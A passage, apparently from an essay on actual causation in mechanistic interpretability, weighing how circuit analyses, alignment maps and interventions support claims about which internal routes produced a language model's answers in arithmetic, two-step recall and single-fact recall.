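Invariance also has a limit, because versions 2 and 4 reduce to the same equation once we remove enough variables. A theory that counts recall but not the switch as a cause must therefore treat some of the removed variables as essential or rely on a difference between the defaults of R and S.

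### What else could have happened

Many philosophers avoid making causation relative to a model by saying that something is a cause if it is a cause in at least one *apt* model. They agree that an apt model must at least be accurate. McDonald argues in *Apt Causal Models and the Relativity of Actual Causation* that even accuracy is relative, because it depends on which possibilities we consider.

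Alice is a pigeon who pecks only at scarlet things. She lives at a factory whose paint chips are all either scarlet or cyan. Alice sees a scarlet chip and pecks. Whether she pecked because the chip was red depends on which chips we consider possible. If we consider only chips that the factory makes, every red chip is scarlet, so a model with the values "red" and "not red" is accurate, and in it the chip's redness is a cause. If we also consider chips of other colours, the model is inaccurate, because Alice would have ignored a crimson chip.

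A theory on which the verdict of any apt model is correct therefore implies, without qualification, that the redness caused the peck. McDonald instead treats causation itself as relative to a set of possibilities, which she calls a *modal profile*. Once we choose the profile, what causes what isn't up to us. On this view, causation is real, but there is no single correct causal structure.

Another of McDonald's examples helps with version 4. Two lamps share a switch and a single piece of wire, so exactly one lamp is on at a time. "Lamp 1 is on" and "lamp 2 is on" must then be two values of one variable. If a second wire is possible, both lamps could be on, so they need separate variables. Similarly, exactly one of the two routes writes on every prompt, so if we consider only prompts, a single variable should replace RW and CW and record which route writes. The switch S is then not a cause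 of the right answer under the Halpern–Pearl definition, because either value of that variable gives a right answer. If we also consider ablations, it is possible that neither route writes, so RW and CW are separate variables, and S counts as a cause again.

The forum post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* describes a similar problem for causal abstraction. In a simple version, a network has two inputs, x1 and x2, which are always both 0 or both 1. A hidden unit copies x1, and the output copies the hidden unit. An algorithm whose hidden variable copies x2 instead gives the same output as the network on both possible inputs. The two also agree if we force both hidden values to 0 or both to 1, since each output copies its hidden value. The algorithm is therefore a valid abstraction of the network, although x2 has no effect on anything in the network.

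On the input 0, 1, the network outputs 0 and the algorithm outputs 1. One commenter replied that no explanation can be expected to hold on inputs it wasn't proposed for, and another suggested attaching the condition "x1 = x2" to the algorithm. The post's author agreed that the condition would make the predictions correct. But the algorithm would still misrepresent how the network works, even on inputs where its predictions are right.

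The author seems right about this, but the problem comes from the choice of interventions. An experimenter can change x1 or x2 without changing the other, even if the two always match in ordinary inputs. Changing x1 from 1 to 0 changes the output, but changing x2 doesn't, so only x1 is a but-for cause. If we consider only matching inputs, x1 and x2 aren't distinct enough to be separate variables by McDonald's standards, and the question of which one caused the output doesn't arise.

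The same mistake could occur in a real experiment on addition. If every test prompt added a number to itself, as in "38 + 38 =", a network that doubled the first number would fit an algorithm that doubles the second. The prompt "38 + 47 =" would distinguish them, because the network would output 76 and the algorithm 94.

### Several circuits in one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests identify a single explanation of a network's behaviour. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network is small enough that they could run every possible circuit as a separate network, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they looked for ways to read every neuron as a logic gate, consistently with the neurons that feed into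 it. They found an average of 535.8 such readings per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

They also started from algorithms and looked for them in the network. At the depth they allowed, 56 different formulas made from AND, OR and NOT compute XOR. For two of these, they used interchange interventions to search for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. They found 159 alignments with perfect accuracy, including some for each formula.

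As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2 percent had exactly one alignment. Networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, though the decline levelled off after four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

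Running a circuit by itself tests only whether it is sufficient, so finding several circuits is less of a problem for claims about actual causes than it seems. On a prompt where both routes hold the sum, versions 1 and 2 each have three sufficient circuits: recall, computation, and the two together. These findings conflict only if someone also claims that one of the three is the circuit the network used.

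A harder problem is that each circuit can be read in many ways. Suppose that a neuron adds two inputs, so its value is 0, 1 or 2, and the network outputs 1 only when this value is 1. The neuron is an OR gate if we count it as "on" above 0.5, and an AND gate if we count it as "on" only above 1.5. On the input 0, 1, the OR gate is on and the AND gate is off, and each of these facts is a but-for cause of the output. Both describe the same activation, but the first compares its value of 1 with 0 and the second compares it with 2. A claim about what the neuron's state caused therefore has to specify the alternative value as well as the neuron.

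Language models are too large for a search like this, but *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour on a task. There are so many possible circuits that some are bound to produce nearly the same final scores, and small differences in score don't change the answer when the right one leads by some margin. Suppose ten components each contribute 1 towards an answer that needs 3. Any three are enough, which gives 120 circuits of three, some with no components in common. Under the 2015 definition, the minimal causes are the 45 sets of eight components, and each component belongs to 36 of these. The definition therefore treats all ten alike, whichever three a circuit search returns.

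There is less evidence on how often this happens in practice. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pretrained models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. This is somewhat surprising, since a wide margin should make it easier to remove some neurons without changing the answer. Setting neurons to zero also gave completely different verdicts on the same neurons than replacing their values with values from other inputs.

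A researcher could also conclude that two answers came from the same mechanism or from different ones, depending on the size of the units used to describe it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) extracted circuits for single examples in five models. Circuits made of large components were consistent across examples of a task, but they were also much the same for unrelated tasks, because they consisted largely of the same blocks of neurons. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to a task but varied between examples.

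Some of the variety is real, however. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite evidence that networks can run several algorithms for a task at once, or several imperfect copies of one algorithm. A test that accepted only one explanation of such a network would be wrong.

### Maps that make any algorithm fit

The choice of variables becomes much freer when a variable need not be a neuron or a group of neurons. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that if an alignment map can be as complicated as we like, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that performs the task, under five assumptions:

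1. The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
2. Different inputs always lead to different states in every layer.
3. In every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

Roughly, the map can work as a lookup table. Each state identifies the input that led to it, so for each swap of values, the table can list the answer the algorithm would give and a state that makes the network give the same answer. The theorem covers interventions that use values the network or algorithm takes on other inputs, which is the kind most experiments use.

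The experiments show that researchers can find such maps even when the network can't perform the task. The researchers used the task with Mary and John, and an algorithm that records the order of the names and then picks the right one. They tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With complex maps, interchange intervention accuracy was close to perfect in untrained models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but a complex map fitted the algorithm to it nearly perfectly at every stage of training.

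If any map were allowed, claims about actual causes would be empty. A researcher could describe even an untrained network as having a recall route and a computing route, then apply a definition of actual cause and get a verdict about them.

The most common defence is to allow only linear maps. In the same experiments, linear maps were almost perfectly accurate only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's performance. In 2025 Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly, although small networks trained to repeat sequences do. If a large model did too, a search limited to linear maps would miss the variable.

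Linearity doesn't rule out every spurious variable either. *Parasite Features* shows that some linear maps can link causally unrelated features so that together they imitate the variable in the algorithm. In one experiment, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotations are less prone to this than more flexible linear maps, but they fail on some tasks that need that flexibility.

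Another defence is to prefer simple maps, but a researcher must then decide how much accuracy to give up for simplicity. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* finds no principled way to decide, and an earlier debate about probing classifiers ended without one as well.

Generalisation is a more promising test. When the researchers fitted the map on one set of names and tested it on another, accuracy was low. A map that works as a lookup table has no entries for names it was not fitted on. But the complex maps generalised to new sentences with familiar names, so the test has to vary whatever the map could have memorised.

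Requiring each variable to have its own place in the network also helps. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a constructive abstraction shows where the network represents a variable, while exact agreement under interventions does not. Claims about particular heads or neurons need no learned map, which is a reason to state claims about a single answer in those terms where possible.

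### Testing and comparing explanations

*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) tests more than thirty measures of whether an explanation is valid. Its benchmark pairs known explanations of ten systems with invalid ones. The systems include a gas, a computer chip and a transformer with weights compiled from a program. Measures based on interventions did best, but interchange intervention accuracy detected only two of six carefully designed errors, partly because it compares only outputs and can miss mistakes about the steps in between.

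The paper's own measure, the *causal abstraction error*, detected all six errors. It tests the variables that an explanation mentions and also sets the components that the explanation leaves out to random values, which should change nothing if those components are irrelevant. Versions without this check missed two of the six errors.

The check also exposes the wrong algorithm in the puzzle with equal inputs, because that algorithm leaves out x1, and setting x1 to a random value changes the network's output. Similarly, an explanation of version 1 that mentions only recall would fail once an experimenter set R to 0 and varied C. Rare errors take the longest to find, because the number of interventions needed grows in proportion to their rarity. The measure also does not test the alignment map, so a map contrived to fit could still pass.

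Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask whether two networks work in the same way without specifying the algorithm. Their method makes variants of each network by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the explanation unchanged, and then compares internal states. Two networks get a high *congruity* score if one network's states are at least as close to the other network's as to those of its own variants.

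The researchers tested this on networks that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10. They wrote six algorithms for the task, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. The average congruity was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the task with Mary and John, it was 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier work that found different circuits in the two families.

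This method still requires choosing a level of description. Sun and Toneva found that definitions of "the same algorithm" that ignore the level give absurd results, so they define sameness relative to a level. The method also requires that someone has already found the circuit. Because it compares networks over many inputs, it can't show which of two routes produced a particular answer.

### Verdicts that stay the same

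When the variables are components that an experimenter can set, no single model gives contradictory verdicts, and there are limits on which models we can use. Actual causation can therefore be relative to a model without being incoherent. When the model of version 2 has only R and C, computation counts as a cause because C would have been enough without R. C would still have been enough without R in the model that adds RW and CW. The two models' verdicts contradict each other only if we state them without naming the variables. However, only the larger model can show which route produced the answer.

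Some verdicts also hold across many models. Suppose we fix the outcome and the "off" values, and accept only models that correctly predict the effect of every intervention on their own variables. But-for causes are then the most stable, because in the but-for test we set one component and let everything else respond, which gives the same result in every such model that includes the component and the answer. Both routes in version 3 are therefore causes in any of these models.

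In version 2, once the model includes CW, recall remains a cause under the 2015 definition even if we add variables for more of the network, because adding them doesn't change what happens when we freeze CW and turn off recall. The same argument applies to any single component that counts as a cause under this definition.

But a component that isn't a cause in a coarse model may become one in a finer model, because each new variable is one more thing that an experimenter can freeze. The switch in version 4, for example, becomes a cause when we add RW and CW. The most detailed model of a network is therefore likely to have the most single-component causes, including some that few people would accept.

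The verdict that an idle route is *not* a cause can be secure too. Suppose the model has a variable for everything the computing route can write, each of these variables is 0 whenever C is 0, and all of them were 0 in the actual run. If we hold them at 0, the rest of the network receives what it would receive if C were 0. So any intervention that makes the answer wrong with C at 0 also makes it wrong with C at 1. Under the 2005 definition, C then fails the sufficiency check. Under the 2015 definition, C is unnecessary to any set that includes it, so it isn't part of a cause.

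The last model in the opening table meets these conditions, since CW and P cover both paths from C to the answer. Another hidden bypass could change the verdict only if the model had no variable for what it writes. In a trained network, an idle route usually writes a little instead of nothing, so the experimenter also has to show that this could not have affected the answer.

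## Three measured cases in language models

We know the causes in the two-route network because we invented its equations. In a trained language model, researchers have to find the routes and then show that a particular answer came from one of them. Published experiments come closest to doing this for addition, questions that take two steps of recall, and the recall of single facts.

### Addition along parallel paths

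Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, completes "36+59=" with 95. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) traced this computation on that one prompt. One set of features estimates the size of the sum and leads to a feature for "about 92". Another set works only on the last digits and leads from "6 plus 9" to a feature for sums that end in 5. Only 95 ends in 5 among the numbers from 88 to 97, so the two paths together determine the answer. Almost no features represent the complete answer before the last layers.

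Ameisen and colleagues then intervened on Claude itself by reversing groups of features, setting each feature to the negative of its normal value. Reversing the "ends in 6" features suppressed the last-digit path, left the size estimate mostly intact, and changed the answer to 98. Reversing the "ends in 9" features changed the answer to 91. Reversing the features for the rough size of the two numbers suppressed the size estimate but not the last-digit path.

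This looks like version 3 of the two-route network, in which the answer needs both routes. If so, each path is a but-for cause of "95", and the Halpern–Pearl definition, the NESS test and Lee and Bareinboim's definition all count both paths as causes. Hall would say both paths helped produce the answer.

But reversing a feature is a stronger intervention than removing it. In version 1, where either route suffices, setting R to 0 leaves z at 4, so the answer is still right, while setting R to −1 gives z = −4 + 4 = 0, which makes the answer wrong. Reversal therefore gives the same result in version 1 as in version 3. For addition this is only a minor concern, because neither an estimate of "about 92" nor a last digit of 5 is enough on its own to give 95.

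An experiment in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) avoids the problem by swapping features instead of reversing them. Claude was completing a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The correct year is 1995, 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal was founded. Claude used the same "6 plus 9" feature here as for 36 + 59. When the researchers replaced it with the "9 plus 9" feature, the year changed to 1998. This supports a contrastive claim about a single answer, that the "6 plus 9" feature rather than "9 plus 9" caused the year to be 1995 rather than 1998. A similar test of the size estimate would put the size features from "36+29=" into "36+59=". If the last-digit path stayed the same, Claude should answer 65.

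The accounts of basing disagree more. McCain requires reasons to be sufficient together, so neither path alone is the basis of the answer. The two paths together may be, if the causal model leaves out the later feature for 95. On Turri's account, the citation is good evidence that the last-digit path manifests a stable disposition, since the same feature has the same function in a very different text. Lindsey and colleagues also found the feature active in a table of astronomical measurements.

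When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and then added the tens. They traced the answer in that conversation too, and found the same features as before and no sign of the carrying procedure. The stronger doxastic account could therefore again count something the model didn't use as a basis.

The working that a model writes before it answers can affect the answer. In one test in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), a model got 19 percent of a set of addition problems right when it was given two thirds of its own written working, and 89 percent when it was given all of it. However, the complete working may already contain the answer, in which case the model only had to copy it.

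### Many small rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) gave earlier evidence that models add by combining rough rules. The researchers studied Llama3-8B and three other models, and concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a proper algorithm or memorized sums. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to reproduce most of Llama3-8B's arithmetic performance, and the researchers could match 91 percent of these neurons to simple rules. One neuron, for example, responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180. On "226 − 68 =", several neurons of this kind each raise the score of 158 a little.

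Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time and tested the model on problems where the rule applied. Accuracy fell from 95 percent by an average of 29 percentage points, so on average at least 3 in 10 of the right answers depended on the rule's neurons.

They give two reasons why other answers survived. Sometimes a neuron had failed to respond to a problem that fitted its rule, and sometimes other rules supplied enough support without it. A neuron that didn't respond contributed nothing, but one that responded and wasn't needed may be a cause under the 2005 Halpern–Pearl definition and part of a cause under the 2015 one. The published averages combine the two cases. Recording the neurons' values on each problem would separate them.

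In another experiment, they chose which neurons to remove for each problem according to the rules that applied to it. Removing 25 such neurons per layer from Pythia-6.9B reduced accuracy almost to zero. Nearly every right answer therefore depended on the group of neurons removed, although the minimal causes may be much smaller. The mechanism is more like a network with many small contributions and a threshold than like any of the four versions.

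*Arithmetic in the Wild* finds more structure in a related model, Llama-3.1-8B. In layer 18, 28 neurons perform much of the addition. They fall into clusters, each tracking the sum in a repeating cycle of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Setting all 28 to zero reduced accuracy from 95 to 24 percent, while doing the same to all the remaining neurons in the layer's block reduced it only to 86 percent.

These are averages too, but they are extreme enough that we can infer something about individual answers. Suppose that both tests used the same 100 sums, of which the model normally gets 95 right. At least 71 of those 95 answers depended on the 28 neurons, since only 24 sums were still right without them. At least 81 of the 95 stayed right when the layer's other neurons were removed, since at most 5 of the 86 right answers can be new. So both must be true of at least 57 answers. For these, the 28 neurons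 contain an actual cause, and the layer's other neurons were unnecessary. We can't tell from the averages whether both are true of any of the other 38.

The clusters also overlap in content. A number's last digit already shows whether it is odd or even, so the cycle of 2 adds no information to the cycle of 10. Even so, removing the two neurons for odd and even on questions about months moved probability from the right answer to its neighbours. Those neurons were therefore a cause of the right answer's probability, but this doesn't show that they caused the model to choose that answer.

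The same neurons help to answer questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. When *Arithmetic in the Wild* patched values from "6+8=" into other questions about months, the model tended to answer "February". Patching in the other direction showed that the model had computed the right sum even for some questions it got wrong, such as twenty months after October. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) also found neurons that models share between symbolic sums, code and word problems. We need evidence of this kind of reuse to credit an answer to a general method, whether we describe the neurons as separate rules or as parts of an algorithm.

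Faster methods may give an incomplete list of causes. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) ranked neurons by a fast approximation of their effects, and the top 40 included only 17 of the 28 addition neurons.

### The carry that the model does not use

*Parasite Features* describes a variable in Llama-3.1-8B that corresponds to the 1 people carry when they add on paper. When the researchers replaced its value in "27 and 64" with its value from "18 and 11", which has no carry, the answer could change from 91 to 81, the result the usual algorithm gives without the carry. But removing the two-dimensional subspace that contained the variable reduced accuracy on two-digit sums only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. Removing random subspaces of the same size left accuracy at about 99.1 percent.

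The variable, like the spurious link between gender and verb number, appears to combine two unrelated directions. One direction separates sums with a carry from sums without, and moving along the other shifts the answer by 10.

Under the Halpern–Pearl definition, the verdict depends on which alternative values we allow. If the variable can take its value from another sum, it is a but-for cause of 91 whenever the swap succeeds. If it can only be removed, hardly any right answers depend on it. A production account based on what the variable contributed in the normal run would give the same verdict as the removal test. Turri's account would too, because the model has no disposition of its own to use this variable as a carry.

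*Parasite Features* notes that later components could have compensated for the removal. Researchers could check this by freezing those components at their normal values and removing the subspace again. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, patching a learned carry subspace did not support a simple causal account of the carry. As the paper points out, the network may still contain information about carries.

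### Tracing through a substitute model

The paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku come from a substitute model, so they are partly guesses about Claude. Ameisen and colleagues trained a second network to reproduce the outputs of Claude's blocks of neurons using features. The largest version for Claude had an average reconstruction error of 21.7 percent. They also built substitutes for a smaller, 18-layer model. The best of these matched the original's most likely token on half of the test prompts, a set that excluded prompts that were very easy for the original.

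To study one prompt, they add correction terms that make the substitute's output match the original's exactly, but the two models may still reach it in different ways. When the researchers made the same change in both, the effects were fairly similar in the next layer but diverged increasingly after that. Interventions on Claude itself are therefore much better evidence than the diagrams of features, which Ameisen and colleagues treat as hypotheses.

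In these interventions, Ameisen and colleagues keep the attention patterns as they were in the normal run. Halpern's 2015 definition allows this, because the frozen patterns can serve as a witness. If the answer changes and the altered values are admissible, the altered features satisfy the dependence condition. This doesn't show that the answer would also have changed if attention had been free to respond. Ameisen and colleagues also usually try several ranges of layers and report the one with the largest effect, so a typical effect may be smaller.

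The diagrams have a more serious limitation for our question, because by default they include only active features. In version 2 of the two-route network, we could tell that recall had produced the answer because CW, the computing route's output, was 0. The diagram would omit an idle backup like this. Ameisen and colleagues give a real case where inactivity matters, in which features for "can't answer" stay inactive because features for familiar names suppress them. They found these by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". They also suggest searching for inactive features that are "one ablation away" from becoming active, which would amount to a search for backups.

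We also can't tell from these cases how often models work this way. Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their published examples from these successes.

### Two steps and a shortcut

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this by identifying Texas as the state containing Dallas and then retrieving its capital, or by associating Dallas with Austin directly, since the two cities must often appear together in its training data. Lindsey and colleagues found evidence of both, in a diagram that contains a two-step path through features for Texas and a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

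Inhibiting the features for Dallas weakened those for Texas and led Claude to name other state capitals. Inhibiting the features that promote naming a capital led Claude to continue with something that wasn't a capital. In the most informative test, again a swap, the researchers inhibited the features for Texas and activated features for California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and Claude answered "Sacramento".

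The swap shows that the two-step path can determine the answer, and that the shortcut was too weak to keep "Austin" ahead of "Sacramento". It doesn't show whether the shortcut could have produced "Austin" if nothing had been raising the score of "Sacramento". Suppose the two-step path adds 4 to the score of whichever capital it selects, and the highest score among the other cities is 2. The table gives the winner and the two highest scores for a strong and a weak shortcut.

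| Experiment | Shortcut adds 3 to Austin | Shortcut adds 1 to Austin |
|---|---|---|
| Normal run | Austin, 7 to 2 | Austin, 5 to 2 |
| California replaces Texas | Sacramento, 4 to 3 | Sacramento, 4 to 2 |
| Two-step path removed | Austin, 3 to 2 | Another city, 2 to 1 |
| Shortcut removed | Austin, 4 to 2 | Austin, 4 to 2 |
| Both removed | Another city, 2 to 0 | Another city, 2 to 0 |

With the strong shortcut, the network is like version 1, and under the 2015 definition the cause is the two routes together. With the weak shortcut, the two-step path is a cause by itself and the shortcut is not part of any cause. The swap can't distinguish these cases, because it gives "Sacramento" in both. Inhibition wouldn't distinguish them either, because Lindsey and colleagues inhibit features by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal values. If they reversed the two-step path, its contribution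 to "Austin" would be −4, and the network wouldn't answer "Austin" even with the strong shortcut.

The diagram shows the shortcut contributing to the answer, so it doesn't appear to be an idle backup like the one in version 2. If the diagram is right, then on Hall's production account both routes helped produce "Austin", whichever column is correct. McCain's verdict depends on the column, because he asks whether each route would be sufficient alone. The strong shortcut would be a basis for the answer by itself, while the weak one would not. On Turri's account, the swap to California is good evidence of a disposition to move from a state to its capital. Claude needed a stronger push when the researchers substituted places that were not US states, so this disposition may be partly specific to states.

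Removing each route separately, and then both, would settle the matter. The routes share the features for Dallas, so the experimenter would have to cut the shortcut's own connection to the output and leave those features intact. Researchers outside Anthropic can do similar work on open models. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traces 50 questions about state capitals in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using the model's own neurons instead of a substitute. It tests groups of neurons by multiplying their values by a chosen factor, and a factor of 0 gives the simple removal needed for the table. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) provides tools for finding and altering circuits of features in models with up to 14 billion parameters.

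Most other work on two-step recall tries to exclude shortcuts through its choice of questions. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* leaves out any question whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in the training data. The best models still combined the two facts in 80 percent of cases when the intermediate step was a country, but in only 5 percent when it was a year. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models learned invented facts through fine-tuning. They recalled each fact perfectly, but without written reasoning they did no better than chance at combining two of them.

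Later models do better on natural facts. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* uses questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 percent of the two-step questions correctly without writing out any reasoning, and Claude Opus 4 answered 31 percent. A model is unlikely to have memorized a direct link between Tesla's death and a chemical element.

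These results show what models can do when a shortcut is unlikely, but not what Claude did when it had one. They could still help answer that question through Hall's "blueprint", a simpler case in which the same process clearly produced the outcome. If a researcher found the same two-step path active on a question without a shortcut, and it behaved there as it does on the Dallas prompt, that would support the claim that the path also produced "Austin".

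The balance between the routes probably varies. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) reports interventions suggesting that direct recall has more influence in weaker models and on harder questions. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) says genuine reasoning circuits are hard to distinguish from reliable shortcuts in models trained on real-world text.

### Single facts from many contributions

Even recalling one fact can involve several mechanisms. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, studied prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly in Pythia-2.8b. They found four kinds of contribution to the right answer:

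- *Subject heads* attend to "Colosseum" and promote things associated with it, such as Italy and Rome.
- *Relation heads* attend to "country" and promote many countries.
- *Mixed heads* do both.
- The blocks of neurons also promote many countries, without favouring the right one.

Chughtai and colleagues call a mechanism *additive* if several components independently raise the right answer's score in different ways and together support that answer, even if some of them would not rank it first alone. They illustrate this with a network that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One component adds 1 if the number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and the network outputs "yes" if the total is more than 1.5. This network is version 3 with different numbers, because both components must add 1 to produce a "yes".

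However, the fact that no single contribution is enough does not mean that real recall works like version 3. Suppose that each of the four kinds contributes 1.2 and the right answer needs 3. Any three contributions are enough, but one or two are not. Removing one kind therefore leaves the answer unchanged, while removing any two makes it wrong. Under the 2015 definition, the six pairs are the minimal causes, and each kind is part of three of them. The 2005 definition and the NESS test count each kind as a cause by itself. Hall would say that all four helped to produce the answer. For McCain, the answer is based on any three of the kinds, or on all four together, but not on one alone.

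The published data don't show which arrangement is correct for any particular fact. Most of the evidence measures each component's direct contribution to token scores, not whether the answer depended on that component. Chughtai and colleagues also count an answer as correct if it is among the model's ten most likely tokens. The correct answer usually ranked first, but when it didn't, the mechanism they describe did not cause the model to choose it.

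They patched the most important relation heads, which did not reduce performance on average, and they conclude that these heads don't depend on the subject. This makes sense if the heads promote countries in the same way whether the prompt is about the Colosseum or the Eiffel Tower, because patching then replaces a value with a similar one. The relation heads may help explain why the model answered "Italy" rather than "Rome", but not why it answered "Italy" rather than "France". To test their role in answering with a country at all, an experimenter would have to remove them or use values from a prompt that asks for something other than a country.

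Subject heads show the opposite pattern. The head that promotes basketball for Michael Jordan still does so when the prompt asks for his country. It has a stable disposition, in Turri's sense, to pass on what it associates with the subject, but that disposition leads to a right answer only if something else favours the right category.

Ameisen and colleagues intervened on a single prompt of this kind. Their 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", which it gives a probability of 65 percent. One path starts from the word "sport" and raises the scores of several sports. The other starts from "Michael Jordan", raises the score of basketball and lowers that of football. Suppressing the features at the start of either path had a large effect on the score for "basketball", but much less effect on the other path. Both paths are therefore causes of how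 high the score was, though not necessarily of the *choice* of "basketball".

Later work suggests that the division into kinds of head is less clear-cut. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) studied questions with several right answers, where a model has to name one after another without repeating itself. Most attention heads contributed moderately to both promoting and suppressing answers, so a head's usual role is an unreliable guide to what it did on one prompt. The components that matter for recall also differ between model families. According to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), recall in Qwen models relies mainly on early attention layers, so a verdict about Pythia may not apply to them.

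A researcher can still use direct contributions to establish some causes from a single run, by calculating them for every token that might score highest. Subtracting one component's contributions from all the scores gives the result of removing that component while freezing everything else. If a different token then scores highest, the component is an actual cause of the answer under the 2015 definition, with the frozen components as the witness. Changes in the normalisation factor wouldn't affect which token scores highest.

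If the same token still comes first, the component may be part of a larger cause, or may have acted through later components. The experimenter would then have to rerun the model with different combinations removed. The four kinds of contribution give only 16 combinations per prompt. Using a single variable for each mixed head would merge what the head takes from the subject with what it takes from the relation. Chughtai and colleagues already separate these two parts when they measure contributions, so an experimenter could also remove them separately.
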